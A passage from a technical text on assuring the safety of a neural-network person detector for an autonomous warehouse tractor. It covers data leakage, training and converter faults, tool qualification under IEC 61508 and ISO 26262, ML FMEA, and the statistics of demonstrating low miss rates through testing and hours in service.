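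Another shortcut is software that searches for label errors by comparing the labels with the predictions of a trained detector. In the 2025 study it helped people correct hundreds of errors faster than they could have drawn the boxes, but even the best methods missed up to 66 per cent of the errors. If both the annotator and the detector overlook kneeling people, the software does not flag the missing labels.

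A manual check of a random sample does not share this weakness. *CROWD* (2026), which presents a collection of dashcam videos with machine-generated labels, describes one such check. A reviewer marked each box as correct, containing no such object or having the wrong class, and then drew a box around every object without one. The sample was stratified, meaning that the reviewer took a set amount from each of several groups. The groups were not based on video quality, so the sample may not have included enough poor footage to judge the labels there. For the tractor, the groups should follow the coverage table, because a missing-label rate of 1 per cent overall could otherwise hide a rate of 30 per cent for people lying down.

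### Separating the test data and freezing the result

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process, so that the network scores better on the test than it would on new scenes. This can easily happen by accident with video. If a person crosses the aisle in four seconds and the camera records ten images a second, the crossing produces 40 images. If the developers randomly put 80 per cent of all images into the training set, the chance that none of the other 39 images from the same crossing as a given test image is in the training set is 0.2³⁹, effectively zero. The network is then tested on people who also appear in its training images, in the same clothes and the same spot.

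The developers should split the data into training and test sets by whole recordings, and preferably also by warehouse, date and person. They can search for near-identical images across the two sets. If the network scores far worse in a warehouse absent from both sets than it did in the test, leakage may have raised its test score, although an unfamiliar warehouse can also be harder for other reasons.

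Test data can also leak through developers' choices. A team that trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test set to select a model, even though no test image was used in training. IET calls for independence between the training and test sets and suggests separate teams, yet its description of test data also allows developers to fine-tune parameters based on the model's performance. Developers who do this need a third set that nobody uses until the choices are final.

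A test set made from separate images can still repeat mistakes in the specification. If both teams work from the same coverage table and it omits kneeling, both sets of images will omit it too. The National Academies therefore recommend that the verification team write its own data requirements, and regard agreement between independent teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This check is useful, but two teams from one company may share an assumption, just as everyone who tested the water alarm assumed that pressure meant water.

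Finally, the developers freeze the data set, give it a version number, and store it with the labelling instructions, the split between training and test, and the reason for every exclusion. IET extends configuration management, the practice of controlling and recording changes, to data. Without it, an engineer might delete 300 blurred images to make training go more smoothly, and nobody would notice that most of them came from the dim aisle. IET warns that removing such outliers can make a system less robust. Comparing the coverage table before and after each change would show the loss. If nobody can rebuild the exact set used to train a network, the team cannot tell which data faults the network has inherited.

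## Avoiding faults in training, software tools and deployment

A sound data set can still produce a bad network. The tractor's developers have to write a training program, choose its settings, pick one of the networks it produces and translate that network for a small on-board computer. A mistake in any of these steps can introduce a fault into the weights or the program that runs them.

Much of this work is ordinary programming. Programmers can specify exactly how the training code, the data pipeline that loads and prepares images, and the inference engine (the program that runs the finished network) should behave. For example, training programs often mirror images to create extra examples, and they must mirror the labels too. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a label box spanning pixels 100 to 200 should move to pixels 800 to 900. A programmer can write a test for this in a few minutes. If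 the code doesn't mirror the labels and no test catches the error, the network learns from boxes on the wrong side of the image, although boxes near the centre stay roughly right and training still appears to work.

Nobody can specify what a neural network's weights should be, so developers judge them by testing the network. *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) points out that techniques for testing trained models assume the training program has no bugs. A team that makes the same assumption may respond to a poor result by collecting more images when the fault is in the code. After correcting the code, the team also has to retrain the network, because the old weights still reflect the bug.

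### Faults that developers report

The best-known catalogue of these mistakes is by Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 1,059 forum discussions, bug reports and code changes from users of three popular frameworks, which are software libraries for building and training networks. Only 149 concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more, and the team sorted the resulting 375 faults into 92 types. Another 21 developers then said which of 15 broader categories they had met. The table gives eight of them:

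| Category | Had met it (%) | Of those, rated it critical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95 | 61 |
| Preprocessing of training data | 86 | 28 |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | 86 | 11 |
| Model type and properties | 81 | 13 |
| Loss function | 65 | 31 |
| Validation and testing | 60 | 25 |
| Activation function | 43 | 0 |
| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24 | 0 |

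With 21 respondents, each person changes a figure in the first column by about five percentage points. The contrast between the online material and the interviews is more useful. Arrays of the wrong shape, which usually stop a program, came up 21 times online and five times in interviews. An unsuitable network structure came up once online and 15 times in interviews, and too little training data came up only in interviews. People seem to ask for help online when a program crashes, and to recall in interviews the faults that didn't stop it. For example, one interviewee had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position, and the program still ran.

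Later studies have concentrated on silent faults. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* found 77 reproducible ones among 1,168 reports about the Keras framework, according to its 2021 abstract. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. It traced 32 per cent to the user's own code, 32 per cent to the framework, 12 per cent each to mathematical routines and hardware, and 8 per cent to compilers. About two-thirds therefore arose outside the code a development team would normally review. But 70 of the 88 came from the bug trackers of software projects, including the frameworks, so the sample probably overstates the libraries' share.

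The tractor's developers should use the catalogues as checklists, because none of these percentages is a failure rate. They should also be careful with tools that claim to find a high share of "real" faults. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined 305 faults from benchmarks that researchers use to evaluate such tools. Only 47 matched their original source in both code and fix and used the original, realistic data. One benchmark fault listed in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) comes from a network trained on 13 examples. *Deep4ge* (2026) avoids doubtful sources by inserting faults deliberately, and records 14,227 training runs across seven fault categories. This makes the cause of each failure certain, but how realistic the faults are depends on the people who chose them.

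### Choices that shape the weights

The architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers, including the size of image it accepts. A typical fault on the tractor would be a network that cannot detect people who appear small in the image. A person with only the top 30 centimetres visible was 34 pixels tall at 7 metres. If the developers shrink each image to a quarter of its width and height so that the network runs fast enough, that person is less than 9 pixels tall. The symptom is a miss rate for small figures that stays high even on the training images, however many the team adds. A larger network is not necessarily safer. One of Humbatova's interviewees had planned at least four layers in each half of a network and got better results with half as many.

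The loss function, which turns errors into the number that training reduces, determines which errors matter. Many loss functions count a person 40 metres away like a person 7 metres away. The tractor has to detect people at 7 metres, and it gets more chances to detect the distant one as it approaches. Suppose the training images show 1,000 people within 10 metres and 9,000 farther off, and treat the loss as a simple count of misses (the figures are invented):

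| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Near people missed | 10 | 50 |
| Distant people missed | 900 | 600 |
| Loss with equal weights | 910 | 650 |
| Loss with near people weighted 20 times | 1,100 | 1,600 |

With equal weights, training favours network B, which misses five times as many people in the zone where a miss can kill. Any weight above 7.5 reverses this. The overall score improves while the score for near people gets worse, so the developers will see the fault only if they report misses by distance. They should also derive the weight from the stopping distance and record the reasoning, because any later change to the weight is a safety decision.

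The learning rate is a hyperparameter that sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. If it is far too high, the loss jumps about or grows without limit, and if it is far too low, the loss hardly falls. Less extreme values can still give a mediocre network with no visible symptom. An interviewee told Humbatova's team that changing the learning rate by a factor of ten or a hundred had altered accuracy by up to 10 to 15 per cent. A correct setting can also be applied in the wrong place. Jiang and colleagues mention that weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, was misapplied to all the parameters when BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, was trained. A systematic search that records every trial protects against poor values, but finding a misapplied setting requires checking the code.

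Developers also need a stopping rule, because a network that trains for too long starts to memorise its examples. They usually stop when the average loss on a separate set of images no longer improves. Suppose they stop after 40 passes through the data, when the network still misses 20 per cent of kneeling people, but 40 more passes would have cut this to 8 per cent. If one encounter in 500 is with a kneeling person, that improvement would lower the average miss rate by only 0.024 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Developers should therefore measure performance on rare cases separately when deciding when to stop.

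### Choosing among networks with equal scores

Developers often train several networks and keep the one that scores best on held-back images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with practically equal scores should not be treated as interchangeable. They call a training method underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on images like the training images but may behave differently on other images.

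In one experiment they trained ResNet-50, the image classifier that appeared earlier in the bit-flip tests, 50 times on the same data and changed only the random seed. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary images and on severely damaged copies:

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
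| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread of their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on damaged images. Even on ordinary images, two of these networks disagreed on 16 per cent of them on average. A larger classifier trained on far more data scored 86.2 per cent on ordinary images, but its scores on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so more data and a bigger network did not remove the problem.

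The damaged images exaggerate what a tractor would encounter, since nobody would deploy a classifier that is right only a fifth of the time. In a second experiment in the same paper, which is closer to practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random start of the final training stage. They tested the networks on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the scores varied more than they had on the standard test. Two of the networks had closely matched levels of certainty on the four familiar cameras but clearly different levels on the new one. The tractor's manufacturer could have the same problem when a supplier replaces the camera's sensor.

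The developers can use the coverage table to write tests for difficult conditions before training, then run every candidate network through them. In a small test, the best score may be partly luck. If ten networks each miss 10 per cent of kneeling people and their misses are independent, the best of them will typically miss only 5 or 6 per cent in a test of 100 encounters. The selected network therefore needs a second test on new encounters. If the candidates' miss rates differ widely, the training data do not determine how a network should treat kneeling people. Choosing a seed that happens to work well fixes the problem for one release, whereas adding images of kneeling people should also help the next.

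### From the training computer to the tractor

Before an image reaches the network, a preprocessing program resizes it and rescales its pixel values. The team that trains the network usually writes this program in Python, and another team may rewrite it in C++ for the tractor. Suppose the training version supplies colours in the order red, green, blue and the tractor's version supplies them as blue, green, red. The network then receives an orange vest as blue. It still recognises most people by their shape, so the tractor passes a demonstration, and the extra misses look like the network's ordinary errors.

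Such a mismatch can also occur in training. Jiang and colleagues describe a program that resized images to 1,024 pixels square instead of 224. The loss and accuracy still changed during training, and the main symptom was that the program ran slowly, because each image had about 21 times as many pixels as intended. For the tractor, the developers can feed the same stored camera images to both versions and compare the arrays number by number before they reach the network. This comparison has an exact correct result, which most tests of a network do not.

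Next, a converter translates the network into a format that the on-board inference engine accepts. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) studied 200 reported problems with converters for ONNX, a common exchange format. About three-quarters of the defects were in the stage that translates individual operations. In a third of the reported failures, the converted network computed something different from the original. In an earlier comparison, *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019), one framework's version of a network assigned an image to class 0 and another's assigned the same image to class 8. The researchers printed the output of every layer and found small differences in computation that can grow through a deep network.

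The version of the tool matters too. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that developers fixed 30.6 per cent of conversion faults by reinstalling the framework or changing its version. An unrecorded update on one engineer's computer could also introduce a fault.

Small computers often need a compressed network. Quantisation compresses a network by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer, which has only 256 possible values, instead of a 32-bit number. If the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart and rounding has little effect. If a single weight is 10 and the scale has to cover −10 to 10, the values are about 0.08 apart, and every weight between about −0.04 and 0.04 becomes zero. Rounding also shifts the network's scores slightly. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a clearly visible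 person whose score falls from 0.98 to 0.96 is still detected, but a mechanic in a dim aisle whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 is not.

Developers commonly check a converted network by comparing its accuracy with the original's, but this can miss changes in individual decisions. Suppose the original network misses 100 of 10,000 people and the converted one also misses 100, but only 40 of them are the same people. The miss rate is unchanged, yet the tractor now misses 60 people whom the original network detected. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) warns that a conversion can preserve accuracy and still reverse the decision for a few per cent of users. It proposes exposing these reversals with a fixed set of probe inputs that takes little enough computation to run before every release.

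The tractor's developers could run such a set through the original network, and through the converted one on the on-board computer. Tiny numerical differences are unavoidable, so the developers need a written tolerance for the scores. They should investigate every case where the original network detects a person and the converted one misses them. The comparison only checks whether the two networks agree, so it will not reveal a mechanic whom both miss. The final safety tests must therefore use the converted network, which is the one the customer receives.

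### Confidence in the tools

A compiler bug can turn correct source code into a faulty product, and a bug in a training framework can turn correct data into a faulty model. One such bug affected the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The model was too large for one processor, so a library called DeepSpeed split most layers across several processors and kept identical copies of a few small layers on each. According to Jiang and colleagues, the bug made DeepSpeed limit the size of weight adjustments on the first processor only, and the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the problem.

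IEC 61508 sorts off-line support tools, which developers use but which do not run in the product, into three classes:

| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Example for the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the running program | Editor for the safety plan |
| T2 | Leave a fault undetected, but not create one | Script that calculates the miss rate |
| T3 | Put a fault into the running program, directly or indirectly | Training framework or converter |

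T3 is the sensible class for training software because the weights it produces decide whether the tractor brakes, even though the definition of T3 refers to executable code and weights could be read as data. A labelling tool belongs in T3 for the same reason. The inference engine runs on the tractor, so it is not an off-line tool and has to meet the requirements for product software. Under the 2010 edition, developers need evidence that a T3 tool does what its documentation states, from validation or a record of successful use. Without that evidence, they need measures to control the faults the tool might introduce.

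ISO 26262 assigns a software tool a confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3, based on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected and, if so, how likely the developers are to prevent or detect such an error. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A converter could reach TCL1 if the developers thoroughly compare its output with the original network. They can't check the training framework's output this way because nobody knows the correct weights, so the framework is classified as TCL3 unless they find another way to catch its errors.

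A record of successful use is weak evidence that a software tool is free of faults, because users don't notice silent ones. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that translates networks written in PyTorch, a widely used framework, into faster code. Of 296 high-priority bug reports from one year, 57 concerned compiled networks that gave wrong outputs without warning. Five leading test techniques together detected only 33.8 per cent of the silent bugs in a benchmark. Li and colleagues used the patterns they found to develop a new technique, which found 23 previously unknown bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Inference engines have similar faults. *Ekka* (2026) describes 90 silent errors from two engines for language models.

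For the training framework, checking each run may be more practical than validating the whole tool. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a program that learns rules from sound training runs and continuously checks them in new ones. One rule would be that BLOOM's copies must stay equal. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within a single training step. But it looks for incorrect operations and was not designed to assess choices such as hyperparameters, so it would not flag the loss that favoured network B.

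The third edition of IEC 61508-3 adds a binding Annex H with new requirements for off-line support tools, which IEC lists among the edition's main changes. The contents list of IEC's 2025 draft includes planning of tool use and qualification, user documentation, and classification "in the usage context". That phrase suggests that a tool's class will depend on how developers use it. The same converter could then need little evidence for a laboratory trial and much more when its output goes into the tractor.

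### One row of a failure analysis

Developers can look for these faults systematically with a process failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a manufacturing method that examines a production process step by step. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts it to machine learning. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and Seifert works for TÜV Rheinland, so this is a developer's own method and not a standard. The ML FMEA divides development into eleven steps, from requests for data to feedback from the field, and supplies a template with typical failures and countermeasures for each.

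The team rates severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. For the reversed colours, a row might read as follows (the ratings and the details of the tractor are invented):

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
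| Cause | Tractor's program supplies colours in reverse order |
| Effect | Network misses a person and the tractor does not brake |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 |
| Action | Compare both programs' arrays on 500 stored images before each release |
| Rating after the action | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 |
| Owner | On-board software lead |

The action lowers only the detection rating, because programmers are as likely as before to make the mistake. If both teams used the same preprocessing code, the occurrence rating would fall as well.

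Teams should use the template critically. Its suggested measure for incorrectly scaled data is automated feature engineering, in which software creates and evaluates new input variables. This would not reveal a difference between two programs. The priority number can also mislead. A nuisance rated 2 × 8 × 5 scores 80, the same as the lethal failure above, so the team should sort the rows by severity first. Khlaaf's objection that such analyses miss failures arising from the system as a whole applies in part. The reversed colours arise between two programs, each of which may look correct to its own team, so the table will include this failure only if someone from each team takes part in the analysis. Schmitt and colleagues say they have yet to demonstrate the method's benefits with a worked application.

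### Records and reproducibility

Developers should be able to identify the exact version of the training code, data set, settings, framework, driver and converter used for each released network, as well as the random seed and the resulting weights. Version control, which stores every change to a file with its author and date, covers the code and settings. The data and weights are often too large for the same system, so teams store them separately and record a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does.

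Fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same network, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the order can change how the result is rounded. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. A small difference between two runs is therefore not evidence of a fault, though the developers should be able to explain it. Frameworks offer slower settings that fix the order of many operations.

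If a second team rebuilds the same weights from the records, the records are complete and nobody has altered the network by hand. This does not show that the network is safe, since the rebuild would reproduce a wrong loss function or a bad labelling instruction too. A fixed seed can also hide a weakness, because a team that always uses the same one never sees the variation between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found.

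Reproducibility helps most when something goes wrong. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) cites an earlier investigation in which only 3 per cent of the deep learning bugs were reproducible. Jahangirova and colleagues reproduced 49 of the 90 bugs they tried. Both groups worked from other people's reports, so a manufacturer with complete records should do much better.

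If the developers correct the labels of kneeling people, retrain, and find that the network now detects the mechanic, the improvement may come from the new labels or from chance variation in training. Reusing the old seed does not rule out chance, because the changed labels alter the course of training anyway. To distinguish the two, the developers need to train several networks with the old labels and several with the new ones, using the same set of seeds for both, and compare the groups.

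## Testing the trained network, and what test results can prove

Before release, the tractor's developers have to check whether the converted network detects people well enough. Engineers verify ordinary software with tests derived from the requirements, measurements of how much code those tests run, reviews by colleagues, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it. According to IET, safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system is deterministic and that it is safe across all its functions. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, but nobody can go through everything it does and show that each part is safe. Its developers therefore rely much more on statistics than they would for ordinary code.

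### What the usual methods still find

Suppose the tractor's conventional program must brake when a person is within 7 metres. If it responds correctly at 6.9 and 7.1 metres, a tester can also trust it at 3 and 12, because the code makes one comparison and treats all distances on the same side alike. The network makes no such comparison to detect kneeling people, so it may detect a mechanic kneeling in blue overalls and miss one in black. Requirements-based tests will reveal that a network never detects kneeling people, but testers need many examples for each requirement to find out how often it misses them.

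Testers can also check relations between outputs, which does not require labels. If they mirror an image, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions, and if they darken it slightly, the boxes should stay where they are. These tests find inconsistencies with little effort, but a network that misses the mechanic in both images still passes them.

Structural coverage measures which statements and branches the tests have executed. A branch that no test reaches may contain a fault, or may not correspond to any requirement. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network because processing a single image executes almost all of the network's code. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is a unit that combines several inputs into one output, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least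 one test image.

The analogy with code is weak because a branch usually handles one identifiable case, whereas a neuron contributes to many decisions and errors come from combinations of neurons. A test set could activate every neuron without containing a kneeling person. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li, Xiaoxing Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network got wrong. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that when they generated tests to increase neuron coverage, the tests exposed fewer defects and the images looked less natural.

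Low neuron coverage may still indicate that the test images are too alike, but an assessor should give no credit for high coverage. The coverage table of poses, clothing, lighting and occlusion is a better counterpart to code coverage, because each empty cell is an untested situation in which the tractor could hit someone.

Reviewers can read the training code, the labelling instructions and the test plan, though not the weights. They can also look through the images that the network got wrong, which can reveal patterns that a miss rate alone would not show. If 40 out of 50 missed people are sitting on trolleys, for example, a reviewer may notice within minutes and trace the pattern back to the labelling instructions.

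Static analysis works as usual on the conventional program and the inference engine. It can also rule out the kind of overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. Suppose a neuron in the quantised network adds up 1,000 products, each of an 8-bit weight with a magnitude of at most 128 and an 8-bit input of at most 255. The magnitude of the sum can't exceed about 33 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer but not a 16-bit one. This limit holds for every possible image, but it doesn't show whether the network finds the person.

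Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and compared them with the verification goals of IEC 61508-3. Much of the research addressed correctness and completeness, but very little addressed repeatability. No paper focused on defining the test configuration precisely or on defending against common cause failure. Research has moved on since, but the tractor's developers can easily neglect the test configuration too. If they do not record the camera, its exposure settings, the inference engine and the version of the weights, nobody can later say which system passed the test.

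### The size of a test without failures

Suppose the network misses a person in a fraction p of encounters, and each encounter is an independent draw from the conditions in which the tractor will work. The chance that it detects everyone in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want to rule out a miss rate of p or worse with confidence C, so they choose n large enough that such a network would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

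(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At 95 per cent confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. At 99 per cent, n is about 4.6/p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss, at 95% confidence | Time for one tractor at one encounter an hour, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3.4 years |
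| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 342 years |

The last row is the tractor's target if it has one encounter an hour and the developers give the whole SIL 2 limit to the network. A determined team can rule out a miss rate of one in a thousand, but at one encounter an hour that result supports a claim of only 10⁻³ dangerous failures an hour, which is a hundred times the limit even for SIL 1.

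Staging the encounters would save time but not labour. If an employee crossed in front of the tractor every 30 seconds, three million crossings would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years without a break. Drawing and validating one box per encounter would take another 190,000 hours at the speed Penquitt and colleagues measured in 2025.

The 95 per cent figure means that a network with a miss rate of exactly one in a million would pass such a test only 5 per cent of the time. The probability that a network that passed meets the target is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible such a low miss rate was before the test.

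A network that only just meets the target will therefore almost certainly fail. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a network needs a true miss rate of no more than about one in 28 million. The developers can make a network that is better than the target more likely to pass by deciding in advance to allow some misses, but they then need a larger test. If they allow one miss, n rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Kläs and colleagues allow many misses in their stop-sign example, where the target is a miss rate below 0.002 at 99.99 per cent confidence. With 100,000 images of stop signs, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149, although a rate of exactly 0.002 would produce 200 misses on average. The test uses only images with stop signs, because images without one can only reveal false alarms.

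### How the assumptions fail

**Independent encounters.** Neighbouring images from a camera show the same person in the same pose, so they are close to being a single observation. A camera that records ten images a second produces three million images in 83 hours, but if each person stays in view for four seconds, those images show only 75,000 encounters. A test of that size without a miss rules out only miss rates above one in 25,000. A team that counted images instead of encounters could therefore believe it had finished the test in a fortnight.

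Separate encounters can also resemble one another. Suppose 100 employees each walk past 30,000 times, which makes three million encounters. Survey statisticians approximate the effective size of such a sample as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of observations per person and ρ is the correlation between observations of the same person. Even if ρ is only 0.01, n_eff is about 10,000. The approximation is rough for events as rare as these, but it makes clear that the team needs more people and more warehouses rather than more hours in the same aisle.

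**A fresh test set.** The formula applies to one network tested once. Suppose a team tests 50 candidate networks whose true miss rates all sit exactly at the limit, so each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

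If the team fixes the list of 50 networks before testing, it can correct for the extra attempts by requiring each network to pass at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/50, or 99.9 per cent. The test then needs about 6.9/p encounters. This correction fails if the developers study the misses, retrain the network and repeat the same test, because they have fitted the network to the test. They need new encounters to test the retrained network.

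**Stable conditions.** A network that passes in one warehouse may exceed the target of one miss per million encounters in another, even if the mix of encounters differs only slightly. If one encounter in 20,000 at a customer's site is with a kneeling person and the network misses half of these people, its miss rate there is at least 25 in a million.

Kläs and colleagues count every answer the network gives outside its operating domain as wrong, so the target also limits how often the tractor can be used there. Even if the network never made a mistake inside the domain, the tractor could be outside it in at most one encounter in a million. Testing the network cannot show whether the tractor stays within that limit, because that depends on floods, visitors and broken lamps.

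Counting the network's misses requires correct labels. If annotators overlook one person in a thousand, the network could miss a person in up to 3,000 of the three million encounters without anyone counting the error.

### Why very low failure rates resist testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, applied this kind of arithmetic to flight control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

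Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could reach such a figure indirectly, by multiplying the failure rates of two different programs. They objected that engineers can't assume the programs fail independently, and that measuring how often both fail together takes as much testing as measuring the low rate directly. The tractor's developers, for example, might test two networks on 3,000 encounters each to support a miss rate of one in a thousand for each network, then multiply the rates to claim one miss in a million for the pair. But both networks may miss a person in a dark corner, so the developers would still have to test the pair on three million encounters to support that claim.

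In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change a belief. Suppose an assessor initially finds every failure rate λ equally plausible, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The assessor's belief about λ now has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), and the probability that the system survives another t hours is

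∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) · e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 3,000 without one. The chance of a million more is about 0.3 per cent. An assessor can be much more confident only if they had strong reasons to expect a low failure rate before testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined other evidence, including good development methods and experience with similar products, and judged that none could justify confidence in extremely low failure rates for complex software.

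Both papers mainly concern failure rates far below the tractor's limit. Butler and Finelli set their threshold at around 10⁻⁷ an hour, and SIL 2 allows 10⁻⁶. A large fleet could accumulate three million hours, though a test programme before release could not. For the tractor, the harder problem is making the encounters independent and representative.

Later Bayesian work has tried to use prior reasons without overstating them. An assessor rarely has a complete opinion about every possible failure rate but may be willing to make one statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the miss rate is at most one in ten million". In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues described a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that takes a statement of this kind and fills in everything else as pessimistically as possible. If θ is the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is at most ε,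 and p is a higher target rate, the confidence that the network meets the target after n encounters without a miss is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The method is pessimistic because it assumes that the miss rate is either exactly ε or just above p, where testing is least likely to expose it. With ε at one in ten million, p at one in a million and θ at 0.9, the assessor needs about 830,000 encounters to reach 95 per cent confidence, instead of three million. With θ at 0.5, the assessor needs about 3.3 million, slightly more than the simple formula requires.

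The saving therefore comes from the prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. Neural networks lack the long record that conventional software has, so it would be hard to defend 90 per cent confidence, before any test, that the miss rate is at most one in ten million. If the assessor can say only that the miss rate is probably below the target, so that ε equals p, the formula gives θ for every n, and testing adds nothing to the guaranteed confidence. The method does at least require optimistic assessors to state their confidence as a number that others can dispute.

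### Hours in service

Manufacturers sometimes argue that a product is proven in use, meaning that its service record shows it is dependable enough. Braband and Schäbe consider this argument for AI, and quote a requirement of 3 × 10⁶ hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. A single unit would have to run for about 34,000 years to meet the SIL 4 requirement. They conclude that such hours are hard to accumulate and that assessors will have to analyse the model instead.

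The figures come from applying the 3/p rule to hours, but they use different ends of the SIL bands. SIL 1 covers failure rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ an hour. The quoted 3 × 10⁶ hours corresponds to the stricter lower limit, while the upper limit would require 3 × 10⁵. For SIL 4, the quoted 3 × 10⁸ hours corresponds to the upper limit of 10⁻⁸, and the lower limit would require ten times as many. Braband and Schäbe take both figures from earlier work without deriving them. A possible explanation is that the European railway software standard EN 50128 prescribes largely the same methods for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and likewise for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A railway engineer might then apply the SIL 2 upper limit to both lower levels and the SIL 4 upper limit to both higher ones, which gives exactly the quoted numbers. An assessor who receives such a claim should ask which failure rate the hours are meant to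 rule out.

For the tractor at SIL 2, the upper limit of 10⁻⁶ requires three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 tractors, each running 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate them in nine months. But those tractors would already be driving among people, so the record cannot justify their first release. The developers could instead run the network on trucks with human drivers and record what it would have done, provided somebody checks the recordings for people it missed.

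The hours must also be free of unreported failures. If the tractor fails to detect someone who then steps aside in time, that person may not report it. If staff report one such failure in ten, three million hours without a report rule out only failure rates above 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is ten times the limit. Braband and Schäbe add that all copies of a trained system must be similar and must work in similar environments, so hours from tidy warehouses do not count towards a claim about a repair shop.

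Strictly, none of the three million hours count as evidence for the network after it is retrained. The retrained network has different weights and may get different encounters wrong, even if its average score has improved. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that were equally accurate but disagreed on individual images.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a less strict answer in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. They combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is at least as good. That confidence limits how strong the claim can be. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old network met the target and 80 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, the confidence that the new network meets the target is at least 0.95 + 0.80 − 1, or 75 per cent. More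 hours with the old network could raise this minimum to 80 per cent at most. To raise it further, the developers need evidence about the new network.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that its output has some property for every input in a defined set. The usual property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount ε. Testers check one image at a time, and even a small image has far more of these variants than anyone could test.

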